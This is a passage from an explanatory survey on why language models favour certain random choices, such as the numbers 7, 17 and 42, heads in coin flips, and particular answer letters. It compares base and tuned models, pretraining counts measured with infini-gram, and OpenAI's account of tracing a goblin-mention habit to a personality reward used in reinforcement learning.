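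Surveys that ask people to pick a number from 1 to 100 are less formal, and their results differ. The blog post *What happens if you ask people to pick a number `at random’* (telescoper, 2018) includes a graph of 6,750 answers in which 69 was the most common, followed by 77 and 7. *The Consistency of Random Numbers* (Nelson, 2013) reports a three-way tie for first between 5, 67 and 69. The YouTube channel Veritasium surveyed 200,000 people. Their most common choices were 7, 73, 77 and 37, and their least common were 90, 30, 40, 70, 80 and 60, according to Upworthy's *Pick a random number between 100. You probably chose 37*.

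### Which preferences match human habits?

The closest match between models and people is the preference for heads. *'Heads or tails?'* (2014) reports that about 80% of people who imagine a series of coin tosses begin with heads. GPT-4o chose heads 85% of the time, which is within sampling error of that figure. But people's preference reversed after small changes to the experiment, such as mentioning tails first in the instructions, and the similar percentages don't show that GPT-4o's would too. Gemini 3 Flash doesn't match people, since it chose heads and tails almost equally often.

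The preference for 7 is the clearest exaggeration. GPT-4o picked it in 97% of calls, compared with about 28% of people, and a low temperature can't explain the excess because the temperature was 1. Always choosing A over B may be an exaggeration too, since *'Heads or tails?'* found that people tend to favour whichever of two options they meet first. But GPT-4o could be favouring the letter A rather than the first position.

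Models and people both avoid round numbers. Ansari found that tuned models give multiples of 10 almost no probability when the range is 1 to 100, and noted that Kubovy and Psotka's account of human choices doesn't include this habit. The Veritasium survey did find it in people, as the six numbers they chose least often were all multiples of 10. Upworthy gives only the order of these numbers, not how often each was chosen, so we can't tell whether models avoid them more strongly than people do.

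The number 42 is harder to explain. It is even and a multiple of 3, so on Kubovy and Psotka's account people should avoid it. It was not among the leaders in the graph that telescoper shared, and one reader of the blog asked why it was not even above average. It did stand out when Nelson asked a second group of people for their favourite number instead of a random one. GPT-4o's usual reply to a request for a random number may therefore be closer to what people say when asked for their favourite. However, according to TubeGraph's summary of the Veritasium video, its makers set aside 1, 100, 42 and 69 before naming the most common choices, possibly because those four were popular. Even then, none of the surveys suggests that people choose 42 anywhere near 78% of the time.

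Claude Sonnet 4.5's 47 and Llama 3.3's 53 are not among people's top choices in any of these surveys. Both still fit the human strategy for seeming random, since they are odd and not multiples of 3.

The models' choice of 3 from 1 to 5 does not fit that strategy, because 3 is the midpoint. Coronado-Blázquez says that people also tend to pick 3 or 4 in this range, citing *Not all numbers are equal* (Towse, Loetscher and Brugger, 2014). But that paper analysed long random sequences, mostly of numbers from 1 to 10. People producing a sequence try to avoid repetition and patterns, which does not affect a single choice, so it remains uncertain which numbers people favour when picking once from 1 to 5.

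The preference for the letter G also has no known match in people, because the human studies described here cover only numbers and coin tosses. G isn't a common first word in English, so the explanation that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed for A and I doesn't apply to it. G is the seventh letter of the alphabet, which suggests a link with the number 7, but this may be a coincidence.

Coronado-Blázquez attributes the models' preferences to human habits recorded in their training text, but did not examine any of that text. If this is right, a model's favourite number in each language should resemble the favourite of the people who speak it. The evidence for this is weak. *Special Number or a Mere Numerical Array?* again found a preference for 7 among people and notes that the Japanese consider it lucky, yet Gemini 2.0 chose 7 least often in Japanese. Llama 3.1 preferred 8 in Chinese,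 which is consistent with research cited by Gauvrit and Delahaye in which lottery players in Taiwan preferred 8 to 7. But it also favoured 8 in Russian, which a Taiwanese habit is unlikely to explain.

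## Does a preference come from pretraining or from later training?

If Coronado-Blázquez is right that models copy human number habits from their training text, the next step is to find that text. But a finished model has learned from several very different collections. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that one finished version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by two other language models, as well as from its base model's pretraining text. Searching the pretraining text for a habit that began in the worked answers would waste a lot of work. It could also produce a false explanation, because trillions of tokens contain every number from 1 to 100 many times, often in contexts that look relevant.

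Asking the base model and its tuned version the same question is an easy precaution that requires no access to the training data. If only the tuned version has the preference, post-training contributed to it. If both have it to the same degree, we don't need post-training to explain it.

But even apart from the midtraining described earlier, a base model doesn't reflect only human writing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have learned partly from the output of other language models. A habit that began in one company's post-training could therefore appear in another company's base model.

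### Computing probabilities instead of sampling

Ansari made this comparison for random numbers, using 18 lines of open models and five ranges, from 1 to 5 up to 1 to 100. Earlier researchers had mostly asked a model the same question about 100 times and counted the answers. That is enough to find a strong favourite, but a number with a probability of 3% comes up only about three times in 100 calls, so a small change in its probability would be lost in the noise. Ansari instead computed the probability of every number from the model's own outputs:

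P(n) = sum over spellings v of n: [p(v_1) × p(v_2 | v_1) × …] × p(stop | v)

Each spelling v is a sequence of one or more tokens. The bracket multiplies the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Ansari computed this product for each number with and without a leading space and added the two probabilities.

The last factor is the probability that the model stops after writing the number. Without it, the probability of 1 would include every reply that begins with 1. Suppose a tokenizer splits 17 into two digits, and a model starts its reply with "1" 40% of the time. After "1", it stops 5% of the time and writes "7" 50% of the time, and after "17" it stops 90% of the time. The probability of 1 is 0.40 × 0.05, or 2%, and the probability of 17 is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.90, or 18%. Leaving out the stop factor would give 40% for 1 and 20% for 17, which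 reverses their order.

The sum of P(n) over the whole range is the probability that the model replies with a valid number and nothing else. Some models rarely do this. In one setting, Qwen3-0.6B began its reply with "Sure" 41% of the time. Ansari divided each P(n) by this sum of P(n) and excluded any model whose sum was below 10%. Without that cutoff, the base version of Mistral 7B would have appeared to spread its choices most evenly of all the models in the study, based on only the 2.7% of its probability that went to plain numbers.

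The calculation has no sampling error, but a mistake in handling tokens would produce plausible but wrong figures. Ansari checked for this by drawing 5,000 replies from Qwen3-0.6B. The most likely number had a computed probability of 57.9% and made up 58.7% of the valid replies. This was the only such check, and it covered one model in one setting.

### Giving both versions the same task

Base models may not answer a direct request, so Ansari gave them two solved examples (a number from 1 to 7, answered with 4, and one from 1 to 12, answered with 9), followed by the real question and "A:", which makes a number the most natural continuation. A tuned model would normally receive the question as a chat message and could open with a pleasantry. Comparing the two directly would mix the effect of tuning with the effect of forcing an immediate answer, so Ansari started the tuned model's reply with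 "Answer:".

The two prompts still differ because only the one for the base models includes examples. Neither example answer is at an end of its range, which may have made the base models less likely to choose the ends.

### What changes after tuning

Fifteen pairs of base and tuned models gave usable answers. For numbers from 1 to 30, the tuned model's answers were further from an even split than the base model's in all 15 pairs. Seven of the pairs are below. The greatest possible distance for this range is 0.967.

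| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| gemma-3-1b | 0.178 | 0.964 | 30 | 15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The base version of gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, gave 17 a probability of 3.06%, slightly less than an even share. The tuned version gave it 99.96%. Ansari computed these figures without settings that discard improbable tokens, so such settings can't explain the difference. When Ansari applied a common setting of this kind, it typically increased the distance by only 0.035.

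Tuning changed the favourite number in 12 of the 15 pairs of base and tuned models. Six base models favoured 17, but only two of them still did after tuning, while five models that had favoured other numbers switched to 17. If all numbers were equally likely, each would get an even share; Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 more than five times that share before tuning and about a hundredth of it afterwards. Tuning also did not push every model towards the same number. For ranges longer than 1 to 10, no number was the favourite in more than 42% of the tuned conditions.

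Some broader habits did change in the same direction across models. Base models gave the multiples of 10 about as much probability as an even split would (99% of that amount for numbers from 1 to 20, 112% from 1 to 30 and 92% from 1 to 100). In tuned models, these figures fell to 12%, 6% and almost zero. The result for 1 to 100 is the most reliable because the shorter ranges contain only one or two multiples of 10, not counting the ends. In that range, base models most often favoured 50 (four of 16 cases), while tuned models most often favoured 42. Searching pretraining text would therefore not explain why models avoid round numbers, at least for models of this size.

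Models already avoided the two ends of the range before tuning. Base models gave the first and last numbers only 30% to 60% as much probability as a typical number in between, and tuned models gave them less than 0.1% as much. The examples in the base prompt left out both ends, which could explain part of the early avoidance, but they also left out multiples of 5, and base models gave those more than an even share of the probability. In the longest range, all 16 base models also slightly preferred odd numbers, and most tuned models preferred them more strongly.

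The preference for 7 also seems to start in the base model. It was the favourite number from 1 to 10 in 11 of the 16 base models. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found the same with a different method. They collected 1,500 numbers from 0 to 10 from the base version of Llama 3.1 and from each of four tuned versions, at two sizes. The most common answer was 7 in the base model and in all the tuned versions, but the base model favoured it by a much smaller margin. On a measure based on squared differences, the tuned versions' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from even as the base model's. West and Potts gave the base model no solved examples, so Ansari's examples are unlikely to explain why base models looked more even.

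Tuning also changed how the models wrote sequences. When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers from 0 to 10 in one reply, the tuned models most often repeated none. The base model most often produced three repeats, which is also the most common result for ten fair draws from eleven numbers. Fair draws contain no repeats only about once in 650 attempts. The loss of randomness can hurt performance in practice. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that could read the model's probabilities, the 70-billion-parameter base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's own tuned version won 17% and lost 67%.

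Pretraining text would therefore be a reasonable place to look for why models prefer 7, but not for why they choose it nearly every time.

### Which part of post-training is responsible?

Jang and colleagues found a way to give the base and tuned versions exactly the same prompt. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's to get the change that tuning made to each weight. They then added from 0% to 125% of this change to the base model and measured how closely the resulting models could follow five requested distributions, including a fair coin and an equal chance of each number from 1 to 5.

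Qwen2.5 7B's average distance from the requested distributions was 0.198 with none of the weight change from later training, 0.459 with all of it, and 0.519 with 125% of it. For OLMo-2 7B, the distances at the same three points were 0.236, 0.317, and 0.410, although the first quarter of the change had no effect. Only the weights differed, so the prompt cannot explain the increase.

Any further training might have the same effect, so Jang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which starts from the same base model and is trained on trillions more tokens that contain no instructions. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the standard tuned version, prompted in its usual chat format, had a distance of 0.540. The worse result therefore came from something specific to post-training.

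OLMo-2's developers released a copy of the model after each training stage, so the distance can be compared across stages. It rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised finetuning, 0.411 after preference tuning and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures don't show what any stage would do by itself. The distance can also grow without reinforcement learning. Mistral 7B's rose from 0.20 to 0.45, and its developers describe its post-training as supervised finetuning. The one clear exception was Llama 3.1 8B when the requested split was 70 to 30, where tuning reduced the distance from 0.15 to 0.02.

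The content of the training examples may matter as much as the type of training. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" version lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised finetuning. The "Instruct" version, which went through the same three types of training with different data, lost only 38% during supervised finetuning and another 23 points during preference tuning. Both versions ended with little more than a third of the original variety. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%, which is partly to be expected because their training did not reward anything related to tasks like story writing.

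Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early loss in the Think version to its narrow data, all of which came from the two models that wrote the worked answers. If one of those models favours a certain number, Olmo 3 could acquire the preference by imitation. A search of Olmo 3's finetuning data would then trace the preference only as far as that model, whose own training data may be secret. The results don't necessarily apply to individual tokens, though, because the tuned models' wording was at least as varied as the base model's, while the meanings of their answers converged.

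Tuning may weaken a model's preference for particular answer letters, since *RBCorr* found that tuned models usually spread their answers over the labels more evenly than base models. Researchers have to compare the base and tuned versions separately for each preference.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in metaphors came from post-training. It is the most complete public account of tracing a word preference to its source.

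OpenAI began investigating in November 2025, after users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation. It checked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" asked to include the word. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and the cause remained unknown.

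Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4. This time, OpenAI broke them down by the personality that users had selected for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as a response from the other personalities. If the model had simply picked up an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly. But the concentration did not prove that training was the cause, because the hidden instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language and might have been enough to produce the goblins.

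OpenAI then looked at reinforcement learning. During this stage, the model writes many responses to the same task, and a scoring system assigns each a reward that determines which kinds of response become more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the responses with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

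The reward explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not those elsewhere, since it applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. OpenAI therefore measured how often the creatures appeared at different points in training, with and without those instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, so the habit had spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded.

Developers often include a model's responses in the data for later supervised finetuning, which could have spread the preference further. OpenAI searched the finetuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" used in the same way, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

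OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5's training had begun before these changes. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, which fits the idea that the habit had passed into the finetuning data. OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress the goblin mentions.

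Each step in this explanation has its own evidence, which makes it much stronger than a guess based on resemblance. Training the same model twice, with and without the reward, would be a still stronger test, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this. OpenAI also doesn't explain why playful responses contained goblins in the first place. Reinforcement learning can only reward words that the model already writes at least occasionally, and that initial tendency could have come from pretraining.

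The investigation depended on records that outsiders do not have: word counts from ChatGPT's responses for each personality, responses from reinforcement learning with their rewards, samples from different points in training, and the finetuning data. It also helped that "goblin" is a rare and conspicuous word. Searching the same data for 17 or the letter A would return a huge number of ordinary uses, few of them related to random choices.

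### Tracing a word preference without internal records

Outsiders can still make some progress by comparing base and tuned models. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied the words that chatbots overuse in scientific writing. They gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had the models continue them. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. The base model's rate is imprecise because it reflects only one or two occurrences in the whole sample, but the tuned model used the word about a hundred times. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in its text than in the abstracts' real second halves.

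Juzek and Ward suspected that the words came from the human judgements used in preference tuning. To test this, they had the tuned model write many versions of the same abstracts, then selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the suspect words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people to choose between the versions, mostly in Africa because companies often hire raters from the Global South. People chose the version with more of these words in 52.4% of the 4,039 ratings that passed quality checks.

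The preference is small, but training on a very large number of such choices could magnify it. The evidence is still weaker than OpenAI's, which came from examining the rewards that shaped its model. Juzek and Ward showed only that a different group of people could have produced similar rewards. Their argument assumes that overused words do not come from imitating example answers, which was also part of Llama's post-training. The OLMo-2 figures cast some doubt on that assumption, because supervised finetuning distorted that model's choices before any preference tuning.

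### Swapping the tuning data

A preference that appears only after tuning can still depend on pretraining, because the same tuning might affect two base models differently. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by swapping the tuning data of two models. They studied cognitive biases, such as the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, rather than preferences for particular tokens.

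Itzhak and colleagues tuned two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Well-known tuned models already existed for OLMo with Tulu-2 and for T5 with Flan. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which fix the random choices in a training run. If the tuning data cause the biases, models that share a dataset should have similar biases, but if the base model matters more, the biases should stay much the same when the dataset changes.

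Each model's score on each of 32 biases compares its answers to a neutral question and to a version designed to trigger the bias. A score of 0 means no bias, 1 means the strongest possible bias in the expected direction, and −1 means the strongest possible bias in the opposite direction. The results for belief bias on logically valid arguments show why the swap is useful. The scores for tuned models are averages over the three seeds.

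| Base model | Before tuning | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The direction of the bias depended on the base model, even though neither model showed much bias before tuning. Swapping the tuning data made almost no difference. Someone who compared only the base and tuned versions would have wrongly attributed the bias to the tuning data.

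Itzhak and colleagues measured how well the models fell into groups across all 32 biases. Their main measure, the silhouette score, approaches 1 when every model is much closer to its own group than to the other. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by tuning data gave 0.028, and random groups averaged 0.014. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had tuned. They conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining.

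The base model clearly mattered more than the tuning data, but 0.104 is a low score, and the pattern does not hold for every bias. Mental accounting, the habit of treating money differently depending on its label, averaged −0.21 when OLMo was tuned on Tulu-2 and 0.14 when it was tuned on Flan. Chance also affected the scores. With Tulu-2, OLMo's preference for keeping things as they are scored −0.53 and −0.44 with two random seeds and 0.27 with the third.

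"Pretraining" is also a broad label here, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in the text they learned from. Itzhak and colleagues used a form of tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, which may have left more of the base model's behaviour intact. The usual tuned version of T5 scores 0.50 on the belief bias in the table, five times as much as the version they tuned on the same type of data. The tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral did not have this limitation, since their developers had adjusted all the weights.

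These findings don't necessarily conflict with Ansari's, because the two studies measured different things. Ansari measured how strongly each model concentrated on a few numbers, and found that this concentration increased with tuning in every pair. Itzhak and colleagues measured whether a model's pattern of biases resembled that of other models with the same origin. Post-training could determine how strong a preference becomes, while the base model influences what the model prefers.

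For numbers, even the direction of the change is hard to predict from the base model's probabilities, possibly because the options start out so close together. In the base version of gemma-3-4b, the favourite number, 5, was only about twice as probable as 17, so a fairly small shift during tuning could have put 17 ahead before further training widened the lead. That shift could have come from the tuning examples, or from something in the base model that its answers to Ansari's prompt did not reveal.

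Swapping the finetuning data could help to separate these possibilities. If gemma-3-4b still preferred 17 after finetuning on OLMo-2's examples, and OLMo-2 preferred another number after the same finetuning, the base model would be the more likely source. None of these researchers tried this with numbers. Ansari writes that the post-training data are not public for any of the models in the study, but Jang and colleagues say that OLMo-2's full training process has been released. OLMo-2 is therefore the natural place to start, since anyone can search its finetuning examples for whatever changed its preference from 19 to 17.

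## Do counts in the training text explain the preferences?

The base version of OLMo-2 7B favours 19 when it picks a number from 1 to 30. If its pretraining text is responsible, 19 should follow requests for a random number in that text more often than other numbers do. Anyone can check this by counting, because the text is public.

The empirical next-token distribution expresses this idea as a ratio:

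share of token t after context c = count(c followed by t) / count(c)

If "Pick a number from 1 to 30:" occurred 200 times and 19 came next in 12 of them, 19 would have a share of 6%.

### Why copying the counts minimises the loss

Pretraining pushes a model towards these shares. Suppose token i makes up a share p_i of what follows a context, and the model gives it a probability of q_i. The left side of this equation is the model's average loss on that context:

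−Σ p_i log q_i = −Σ p_i log p_i + Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the continuations, which training can't change. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting anything other than the text's shares. It can't be negative, because log x is never greater than x − 1. That makes its negative, Σ p_i log(q_i / p_i), at most Σ (q_i − p_i), which is at most zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The extra loss is zero if q_i equals p_i for every token, and positive otherwise. In the earlier 62–38 example, the extra loss from predicting 50–50 was 0.029.

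A model that could set its probabilities separately for every context would do best by copying the counts in the training text. Real models use the same weights for all contexts, so a change that improves one prediction can make others worse. We therefore have to measure how closely they copy the counts.

### Counting any string in a very large text

Rereading trillions of tokens for every count would take far too long. Infini-gram, a tool that Liu and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this with a corpus index called a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some point in the text to its end. The tool sorts all the suffixes alphabetically and stores their starting points in that order. For the text "to be or not to be", the sorted list is:

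| Place in list | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | be |
| 2 | 2 | be or not to be |
| 3 | 4 | not to be |
| 4 | 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | 5 | to be |
| 6 | 1 | to be or not to be |

Every occurrence of a string begins a suffix, and sorting puts these suffixes next to each other. The suffixes that begin with "to be" are in places 5 and 6, so the string occurs twice. To find such a block in a long list, the tool checks the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the edge of the block, and repeats. In a text of 7.4 trillion tokens, about 43 halvings are enough to find each edge. The suffixes within a block are sorted by their next token, so the same kind of search gives the count for each continuation.

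Building the index takes the most computing resources. For *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the Olmo 3 base models. Indexing took seven days on 16 machines with 380 processor cores each, and the project needed about 100 terabytes of storage.

As a hypothetical example of how to use the counts, suppose an exam format occurs 10,000 times in a corpus, and the answer is A 3,100 times, B 2,600, C 2,400 and D 1,900. We ask a model questions in the same format and average the probability it assigns to each letter across the questions.

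| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the text | 31% | 26% | 24% | 19% |
| Model's probability | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Difference (points) | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The differences add up to 18 percentage points, so the total variation distance is 0.09. How good a match that is depends on how uneven the two rows are. The text's shares are 0.07 from an even split, and the model's are 0.15. The counts would therefore explain the order of the four letters, but only about half the strength of the preference.

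The number of occurrences also matters. If the format had occurred only 100 times, the counted shares would typically differ from the long-run shares by about 0.07 through chance alone, so we could learn little from a distance of 0.09.

### How often do models match the counts?

Izzo compared counts in the Pile with the predictions of Pythia, a family of open base models trained on it. The models had between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and the contexts were 1 to 64 tokens long. Most strings of 20 or more tokens occur only once, so a plain random sample of contexts would have been of little use. Izzo instead grouped contexts by length and frequency and drew similar numbers from each group where possible, for a total of about 84,000.

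For 20% of this sample, the model matched the counts almost perfectly, with a distance of 0.0056 or less. This figure depends on the mix of contexts that Izzo chose, so the share could be different in ordinary text. Many of the best matches were templates and computer code that occur thousands or millions of times and almost always continue in the same way.

Many of the worst matches were contexts that occur only once or twice, where the counts are a poor standard. The Pile contains "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" once, so the counts give a probability of 100% to whatever came next. The model spread its probability over many continuations, which is the better prediction for new text.

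More surprisingly, the models also matched the counts poorly for some contexts that occur at least 10,000 times. These tended to have many possible continuations. Among frequent contexts, the rank correlation between the entropy of the continuations and the 12-billion-parameter model's distance from the counts was 0.81. For example, the computer tag "<type>" occurs 18,562 times in the Pile, and its continuations are as varied as 47 equally common tokens. The model's prediction was as varied as about 970 equally likely tokens, and its distance from the counts was 0.77. Among frequent contexts with high entropy, predictions tended to be closer to the counts when the context was longer (the rank correlation between length and distance was −0.70).

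Izzo tested some possible reasons for the mismatches. One is that training cuts the Pile into blocks of about 2,000 tokens, and the model predicts each token from everything before it in the block. When "<type>" occurs in the middle of a block, the model also has hundreds of earlier tokens as context. Strictly speaking, the loss therefore favors matching only the counts from the starts of blocks. But the models' predictions were closer to the ordinary counts. Block starts provide only about one occurrence in 2,049, which makes their counts noisier, and the predictions hardly depended on where the blocks began.

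The simplicity of the model's final step can't explain most of the mismatch, at least for these 84,000 contexts. The 2.8-billion-parameter model computes every logit from a list of 2,560 numbers that summarises the context, so it may be unable to express the text's distributions. But Izzo fitted the best possible predictions under this restriction alone, and they came much closer to the counts than even the largest model did. Chance in training accounts for some of the mismatch, since models trained with different seeds also differ from each other.

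### Why arbitrary choices are a hard case

Many prompts that ask for an arbitrary choice never occur in the training text. Satla and Nagaraj's request to choose among ZK, MP, RV and QT is almost certainly one of them. The ratio is then zero divided by zero, so the counts give no prediction. Infini-gram can instead use the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the corpus, but Izzo left such cases out because the pretraining loss gives no reason to expect a model to match these substitute counts. The ending can also be misleading. If the longest match is "Answer:", the substitute counts draw on every "Answer:" in the corpus, from exam papers to customer-service pages.

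A request for a number from 1 to 100 has a further problem, because it has many possible continuations. If all 100 numbers were equally common, the entropy would be 4.6, which is within the range of 3.9 to 6.0 for Izzo's examples of frequent contexts that the model fitted badly. Coin flips and option letters have much lower entropy, at most 0.7 for two outcomes and 1.4 for four, so this problem should affect them less.

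When the Pythia models fitted the counts badly, they were usually too uncertain, as with "<type>", rather than confident in the wrong token. This is consistent with Ansari's finding that many base models spread their choices fairly evenly over the numbers from 1 to 30, but it can't explain why a tuned model such as gemma-3-4b gives 17 nearly all of the probability. Izzo studied only base models, and there is less reason to expect tuned models to match pretraining counts, because post-training has changed their weights.

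### How much do simple frequencies explain?

Even if a whole prompt never occurs in the training text, its last few words usually do. A word's 5-gram probability is the share of occurrences of the previous four words that are followed by that word. Its unigram probability is its share of all the words in the text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tests how well such counts predict what models do in sentences that are absent from their training text.

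Michaelov and colleagues computed the probabilities that 1,418 model snapshots, taken at different points in training, gave to words in these sentences. The models had three kinds of architecture and up to 12 billion parameters. They then predicted the logarithm of each probability from the word's unigram probability, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. When a four-word context did not occur in the corpus, they used a shorter one.

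The three measures explained the most variance early in training, between 86% and 98% depending on the model. The fit then worsened, especially for the largest models, but the measures never explained less than half of the variance. Even late in training, models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts justified. This supports the idea that a token's overall frequency can raise its probability in contexts where there is no particular reason to expect it.

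This doesn't mean that frequency explains half of a token preference. Words in ordinary sentences differ enormously in probability, and a rough measure can predict much of that variation without predicting whether a model will prefer 17 or 19. Michaelov and colleagues also found little difference between using counts from the model's own training text and counts from another corpus. Their measures therefore capture regularities common to English text, which helps little in finding out what a particular model learned from a particular corpus.

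An older result, from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), concerns preferences between labels more directly. GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 topics, with the same number of texts on each, by writing the name of the topic. It chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The correlation between how often GPT-3 chose a name and how common that name was in books was 0.67. The paper used Google's count of words in books in place of GPT-3's training text, which was not available. With only 14 names, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

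Numbers in real-world data tend to start with small digits. Under Benford's law, the digit d comes first with a probability of log10(1 + 1/d), which is 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) counted the digits in OLMo-2's pretraining corpus and found that small digits were more common there too. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers, overall, used all ten digits equally often. The models wrote too many small digits. In Mistral 7B's answers, 1 often made up over 12% of the digits, rather than 10%. When an answer was wrong, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be small.

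The models seem to have learned this preference from the text, but most of them were trained on other corpora, and Shao and colleagues don't claim that the digit frequencies caused the errors. When they switched off the 0.01% of internal units that most favoured the digit 1, Mistral 7B's share of 1s in one task fell from 21.6% to 10.7%, but its answers didn't become more accurate. The experiment helps locate the preference within the model, but doesn't identify the training text that produced it.

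The same counts don't explain which numbers models pick at random. Most models favour 7 when they pick a number from 1 to 10, but they would favour 1 if they followed overall digit frequency. Under Benford's law, 7 would be the first digit of only about 6% of numbers. To explain this preference, we would need counts from text where people pick or discuss random numbers.

### Coin flips: a trace that failed

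Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, looked for this more specific evidence about coin flips. They asked six tuned models to flip a fair coin once. At a temperature of 1, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 gave heads every time. GPT-3.5 gave heads 90% of the time, GPT-4 89% and Qwen 2.5 81%, compared with about 80% for people.

They also asked for 20 flips in a row. More than 94% of the sequences began with heads, and the models switched between heads and tails too often. A fair coin changes sides 3.5 times in eight flips on average, but most of the models changed about five times, even at high temperatures. People also switch too often, but only about 60% of the time, or a little over four times in eight flips. GPT-4 was an extreme case, giving a second H a probability of only 0.1% after a single H.

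Van Koevering and Kleinberg found very few written-out coin flips for the models to imitate, although imitation is the obvious explanation for the preferences. They searched for sequences of at least ten flips in 2.1 million documents from two web collections, Wikipedia and a question-and-answer site about statistics, and found no more than 17. The statistics site contributed 13 of these, with 161 flips in total. Those flips did alternate slightly too often, at 58%.

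They then used infini-gram to count short strings of the letters H and T in six large corpora. After an H, another H followed between 62% and 81% of the time. After a T, H and T were about equally common. A model that copied these counts would repeat heads too often, but most of the models they tested switch too often.

The mismatch is less informative than it seems, because the strings have little to do with coins. Van Koevering and Kleinberg retrieved 2,202 documents with such strings from Dolma, the open collection behind the OLMo models. About 65% were computer code, and none mentioned coin flips near the letters. There is no reason to expect a model to follow the statistics of variable names when the prompt asks for a coin flip. The counts rule out the explanation that H and T usually alternate in text, but they don't show how people order the letters when they write about chance.

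The shortage of real flip sequences isn't conclusive either. Two of the 17 sequences came from a sample of a million Dolma documents. At that rate, a corpus of a billion documents would contain 2,000 such sequences, though the sample was too small to estimate the rate well. We also don't know how closely these collections resemble the unpublished training data of GPT-4 or Llama 3.

Some of the other tests are more convincing. If a model were reciting stored sequences, it should be able to continue one from its beginning. Van Koevering and Kleinberg took coin-flip sequences that five models had written, cut them off after 4 or 10 flips and had the same model continue. The new flips agreed with the original ones about half the time, as expected by chance, and no continuation matched its original exactly. The continuations did tend to switch between heads and tails about as often as the originals.

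The habit also didn't depend on the word "coin". Models switched too often when they generated random bits, took random steps to the left or right, or assigned patients to treatment and control groups. They switched most when assigning patients, up to 80% of the time in a small version of Llama 3.1. But the 1,679 two-valued sequences that the researchers collected from documents with clinical language switched only 33% of the time. The researchers suspect that models instead learn the habit from descriptions of balanced procedures, such as assigning every other patient to treatment, but they didn't test this.

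Tokenization is harder to rule out as an explanation. When the flips had spaces between them, each H or T was a single token, and the models still switched too often. But when Llama 3 8B wrote the flips without spaces, its switching rate fell from 65% to 38%, below the 50% expected of a fair coin. Van Koevering and Kleinberg also blocked tokens that contain several flips, such as HT, and saw no significant change in Llama 3.1. This test could not have shown an effect, because the model had not been writing such tokens under the prompt they used.

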